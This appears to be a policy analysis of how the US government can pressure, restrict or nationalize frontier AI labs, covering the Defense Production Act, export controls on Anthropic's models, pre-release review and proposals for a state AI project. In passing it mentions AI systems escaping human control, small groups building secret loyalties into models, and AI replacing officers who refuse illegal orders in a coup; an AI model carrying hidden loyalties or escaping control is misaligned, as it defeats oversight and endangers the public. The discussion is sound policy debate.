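The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic despite this evidence, because the majority thought motive was irrelevant. If that ruling stands, the label may be more useful than Title I for putting pressure on labs. It can't force a lab to supply anything, but it can make refusing very expensive. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

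Objections to this kind of pressure have come from both left and right. Republicans had called Biden's reporting rule "overreach", and Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth's threat was far more coercive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former military service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed one for the government. In July, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill in Congress included language to stop officials from labeling a US company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

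### Keeping new models off the market

Title I is a poor tool for stopping a model's release. Its main purpose is to get goods delivered, and using it to control which civilians may use a model would probably require a finding of scarcity. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) found no clear basis in the DPA for making labs submit models to government vetting, and concluded that courts would probably also reject IEEPA and the Communications Act as a basis for such a requirement. The administration used export controls once and otherwise relied on requests.

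Its concern began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April but gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that this forced both models out of public access. Export controls formally restrict only foreign access, but Anthropic probably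 could not keep the models open to the public while reliably excluding every foreign user.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, after telling officials which partners would take part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working toward general access as fast as it could. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8. No one has pointed to a statute that required OpenAI to wait.

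Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

By December the government's requests covered research as well as releases. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since other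 countries and labs may make the same discoveries.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in which the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although Congress never gave it that job. OpenAI consented two weeks after the government restricted its main competitor's models, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary. Any lab would have noticed those restrictions, though nobody has shown that OpenAI consented out of fear.

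Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders would struggle to detect favoritism under unpublished rules, and a lab that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge in court. The Center gives the example of a White House that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened.

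The security case for some delay is still strong. Ball and Frazier, who oppose mandatory vetting, accept that labs know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it. Small businesses and local governments are especially badly prepared. Ball and Frazier suggest that labs voluntarily give the Commerce Department's AI testing center two or three weeks with a model before its release. If testers find a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing fund to help potential victims find and fix their weaknesses.

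GPT-5.6's 12-day delay was shorter than that, and it is a minor drawback if defenders use the time. But a voluntary system fails when a lab refuses. Labs in a hurry to release are the most likely to refuse, and the government would then have to allow the release or use a power that doesn't clearly apply.

### Proposals for an explicit power to block or shut down

Even the Center for American Progress wants the president to have some power of this kind, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its plan would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily when frontier risks require it, but does not set a maximum number of days. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These checks would apply whichever law the president used, so the president could no longer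 avoid them by using export controls. The Center describes two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would let the government act earlier, by blocking risky training runs before there was a finished model to restrict. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A jump in ability would trigger this delay, even if no official had found a particular danger. The plan adds mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

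Anthropic has invited the government to block its work even as it fights the Pentagon in court. Its complaint, though, is about officials punishing a company for its views and its contract terms, and a law that applied to every frontier lab would give officials less room to do that. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September, but that is not the same as accepting a power to block their own training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules for their own benefit, Axios reported in December.

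Sacks has a point about incentives, since the largest labs can best afford evaluators and delays. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would limit the burden on smaller companies, though they would still affect any newcomer that caught up. Under the Center's plan, a lab could win its appeal after the model had lost much of its value, because a court can take months to decide a case and a new model may lead the market for only a few months. A short, fixed time limit would protect the lab better than a right to sue.

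## Putting AI development under state direction

A lab that receives a rated order or an export ban still decides what to build next. The strongest proposals would give that decision to the government, either through contracts that make the labs part of a national defense project or through nationalization (government ownership or direct control of the companies).

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known prediction of state-directed AI development comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected shocking advances in 2025 and 2026, a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and a project under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than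 people, to follow by 2030. He argued that officials would come to treat the technology more like nuclear weapons than like the internet, because a lead of a few months might then decide a war.

The next premise is that a model's weights can be stolen. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could ever protect them from Chinese intelligence services working at full strength. Protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure government facilities and physical defense of the data centers. He thinks the need for this security is nearly enough by itself to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is blunter, calling all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party), a claim outsiders cannot check.

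The race with China makes theft matter more. A country that is comfortably ahead can delay a training run for three months without losing its lead when its safety tests look ambiguous. Competing labs would have to agree on such a delay, and one of them might refuse. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for a period when the situation changes weekly.

Aschenbrenner's last premise is that elected governments should control advanced AI, as they control armies in democracies. He sees no reason to leave comparable power with a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries. The labs' special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

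None of this requires the government to own anything. Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalization is possible but expects something smoother, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs might agree more or less "voluntarily" to merge and form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, which Congress would fund. The chapter does not mention the DPA.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, not normative, but much of the chapter argues that a government project is the only sane option. The two claims need separate tests, because a government could take over for bad reasons or fail to act on good ones. His recommendations are more modest. He wants the government to start early enough to prepare, the Senate to confirm the key officials, and democratic allies to take part. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects would get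 a share of the peaceful benefits, and companies would go back to developing civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

By December 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast looks more accurate about technology and mood than about institutions. He expected an early scare, such as an AI that could hack critical systems by itself, and Anthropic's Mythos came close to that in April. Officials responded with export controls, a review of new models and, later, a request to pause cryptography research. OpenAI consented to a restricted launch, but not entirely freely, much as Aschenbrenner implied when he put "voluntary" in quotation marks.

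Aschenbrenner's prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true, but so far the labs have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and private companies rather than Congress are paying for the largest data centers. The Pentagon spent much of the year in court against one of the labs it would need most. Its contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, which Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls "chump change" by defense standards. President Trump compared the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to apply AI to scientific research and leaves the labs independent.

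### The Commission's request for a DX rating

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under the DPA.

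A DX rating would let a project like this skip the long waiting lists for chips, transformers and gas turbines. But an "ecosystem" has no clear boundary. If every chip and turbine bought for AI carried a DX rating, the rating would no longer help officials choose among AI projects, and other defense programs would lose their place in line. A rating also cannot create a program, so someone would first have to decide what the government was buying, from whom and for what purpose.

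The Commission's reasoning on these points was thin. Its recommendation includes no budget, lead agency or safety requirement. Its definition of AGI is confused, since it covers systems "as good as" people but then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the Commission's key findings on AI don't make that claim. They describe Chinese investment and military uses, put the United States ahead in models, computing power and advanced chips, and call China's progress mixed. They also list "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's handicaps, a criticism that could also apply to the state-directed program the Commission proposes.

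All 12 commissioners voted for the report, so the idea had support from both parties, but it had less support from those who would have to carry it out. In February, Axios (2025) found broad support in Washington for outcompeting China, but also a preference for a light touch with the AI industry.

### How much computing power a project could gather

Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that such a program could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the threshold in Biden's reporting rule.

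Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. First, they assumed three years of spending at the Apollo program's peak share of US economic output, about 0.8 percent, which today would be $244 billion a year. They also assumed that 80 percent would go to hardware and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing every year. A 100-day run using the chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed would then perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Second, they projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project would get most of the AI chips in the country, equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. That gives 3 × 10^29 operations.

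Running those chips at one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts. The authors suggest using the DPA to prioritize the project's equipment orders. They also suggest requisitioning power from nearby plants, which has a weaker legal basis because Congress let the DPA's requisition title lapse in 1953. The government would have to rely on the priority and allocation powers of Title I instead.

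The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and it is not a prediction that the project will happen. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them. Developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before a run this large, which takes time regardless of budget. The three years of spending would have had to begin around 2025, so a government project that has not yet started would probably miss the 2027 date.

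Berg and Ho calculate that pooling existing chips would still give the biggest project four to five times as much computing power and move progress forward by about a year. Merging the labs alone would provide far less computing power, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The government would also need the cloud companies' chips, and taking those from paying customers would mean using the allocation power on a scale without modern precedent.

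### One project or several

More computing power would help only if the project used it well. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared the options in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, but stresses its uncertainty.

They grant several of Aschenbrenner's points. A single project would face no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. It would have fewer security systems to defend and closer help from the government. Pooled computing might extend the lead over China and leave more time to pause at a dangerous stage. Another argument for one project is that each additional lab at the frontier adds a chance that somebody will build a system nobody can control.

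But each of these advantages could shrink. China might respond by centralizing its own work and trying harder to steal the weights, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucratic delays could use up the time saved by pooling computing power. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, a rival such as China would sabotage its project, first with spies and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. A huge, publicly announced site would be an obvious target. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the premise used to justify racing China also counts against it. If superintelligence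 would give its owner overwhelming military power, a race toward it gives the losing side a reason to go to war, the leader a reason to neglect control of the system, and the winner's own government a dangerous amount of power.

These arguments don't show that private development is safe. Rivals could sabotage a private lab too if they thought it was close to superintelligence. The arguments are strongest against the Commission's version, a declared race, and weaker against a quiet effort to secure the labs.

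Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. A single project would remove the competitors best able to notice wrongdoing, and it would bring the most capable AI close to one president. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do their work instead. A small group could also build secret loyalties into a model that the rest of the government then used.

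AI could replace the officers who refuse illegal orders, who are one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on. This is a serious problem for his chain-of-command premise. Judge Lin's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic is also a cause for concern. Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that a private lab's chief executive could attempt a coup too, with fewer constitutional checks. Several competing labs under government supervision might be safer than either state control or a single private lab, because others would be in a position to expose an official or executive who abused their power.

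Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems escaping human control below 10 percent. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. The researchers also admit that one project might be able to achieve good security when several could not. They think the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project might only train and test models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments, which might be harder for any one leader to control.

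### Securing the labs without owning them

If theft is the main worry, the government could require or provide strong security at every frontier lab and leave the companies separate. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, and expects labs to accept high standards if they have to do so to stay in a very profitable business. Defense contractors already follow government rules on vetting staff and guarding facilities when they handle classified work, and most of them remain private.

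The DPA provides only part of the authority the government would need to impose security requirements on frontier labs. The government could use the act's information-gathering power to make labs report how they protect their model weights, as Biden's order did, but not to make them improve that protection. The Pentagon could write security terms into its own contracts, but these would not cover labs that did no defense work. A rule for all frontier labs would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress passed it.

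Mandatory security also would not stop labs from racing each other. Preventing that would take a further measure, such as Forethought's suggestion that labs get approval from a central body before training significantly more capable models. But mandatory security would address Aschenbrenner's most urgent premise, and the government could tighten or relax the requirements as evidence came in, which is harder to do with a merger.

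### The politics of control and ownership

Government control of AI was already a political issue in 2024. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump, said in podcast interviews late that year that Biden officials had told him not to bother funding AI startups. By his account, they planned to let two or three large companies operate under close state control, and compared this to how the government had classified areas of physics during the Cold War.

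The Biden administration's published policy does not fit Andreessen's account well. Biden's order put no limit on the number of companies. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models with openly available weights for the time being. A government that wanted only two or three developers would surely have restricted them. Officials may still have speculated in private about a more controlled future. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Biden's policies basic guidelines and voluntary agreements. That description understates a compulsory reporting rule, but it is closer than Andreessen's to what the government did.

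In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), a holding worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman wanted other leading labs to do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). Earlier in the year he had said that AGI "might be better" as a government project (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*), but he told the same audience that nationalization didn't seem "super likely" (Futurism).

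Senator Bernie Sanders wants half the stock of the major AI companies to be held in a fund for the public. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. A companion article, *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective work, and that any public bailout should therefore bring public ownership. David Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

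Such shares would give the public some of the profits, but they would do little for safety and might harm it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government whose fund grows with AI stocks has a reason to remove regulation and suppress competition. The same blog's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues instead for waiting until the companies fail and then turning them into national laboratories. Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. The Associated Press reported that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading, in November.

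Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, would nationalize the AI companies immediately and without paying for them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) presents AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires, and cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman also accuses Anthropic of wanting permission for models to kill up to 50 people, because its draft bill would let regulators block models above that level of harm. That reading is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. But his central argument doesn't depend on it. If the people building AI believe it is this dangerous, it is reasonable to ask why they should decide how much of the risk everyone else must bear.

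In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman says that the owners should get nothing and that the DPA "can be the lever of victory". The DPA is poorly suited to confiscation. Title I lets the government direct a company's orders and output but does not transfer ownership. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and half of Anthropic alone would cost about $875 billion at its first-day price. The 15 percent limit in the pending renewal bill would generally rule out using DPA money for a stake that large.

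Even a lawful takeover might not give the government what makes a lab valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers carry in their heads. The DPA's priority power doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could end up with the weights and buildings while the people who know how to make the next model leave for other jobs.

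Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that officials would pick winners, that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that the country would lose the private experimentation that gave it its lead. The best evidence is the Trump administration's recent use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' outputs.

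Thierer's warning applies to small government stakes as well as large ones, because the government can influence a company without owning a majority of it. The argument is less convincing when it treats licensing, safety review and ownership as versions of the same mistake. Airline regulation, one of Thierer's main examples, protected established companies from competition, but a badly run airline could not endanger the whole country. The United States has long relied on private companies for military technology while keeping strict public control over it.

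### Public opinion

Polls show strong support for AI safety rules, which is different from support for state control. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy nonprofit. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI.

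The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent favored fast, unregulated development.

None of these questions covered the DPA or offered a choice between strictly regulated private labs and government-run ones. Someone who wants independent experts to test models may not want the government to build them. Both surveys also came before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and before Trump proposed taking shares, so they don't measure public opinion of either.
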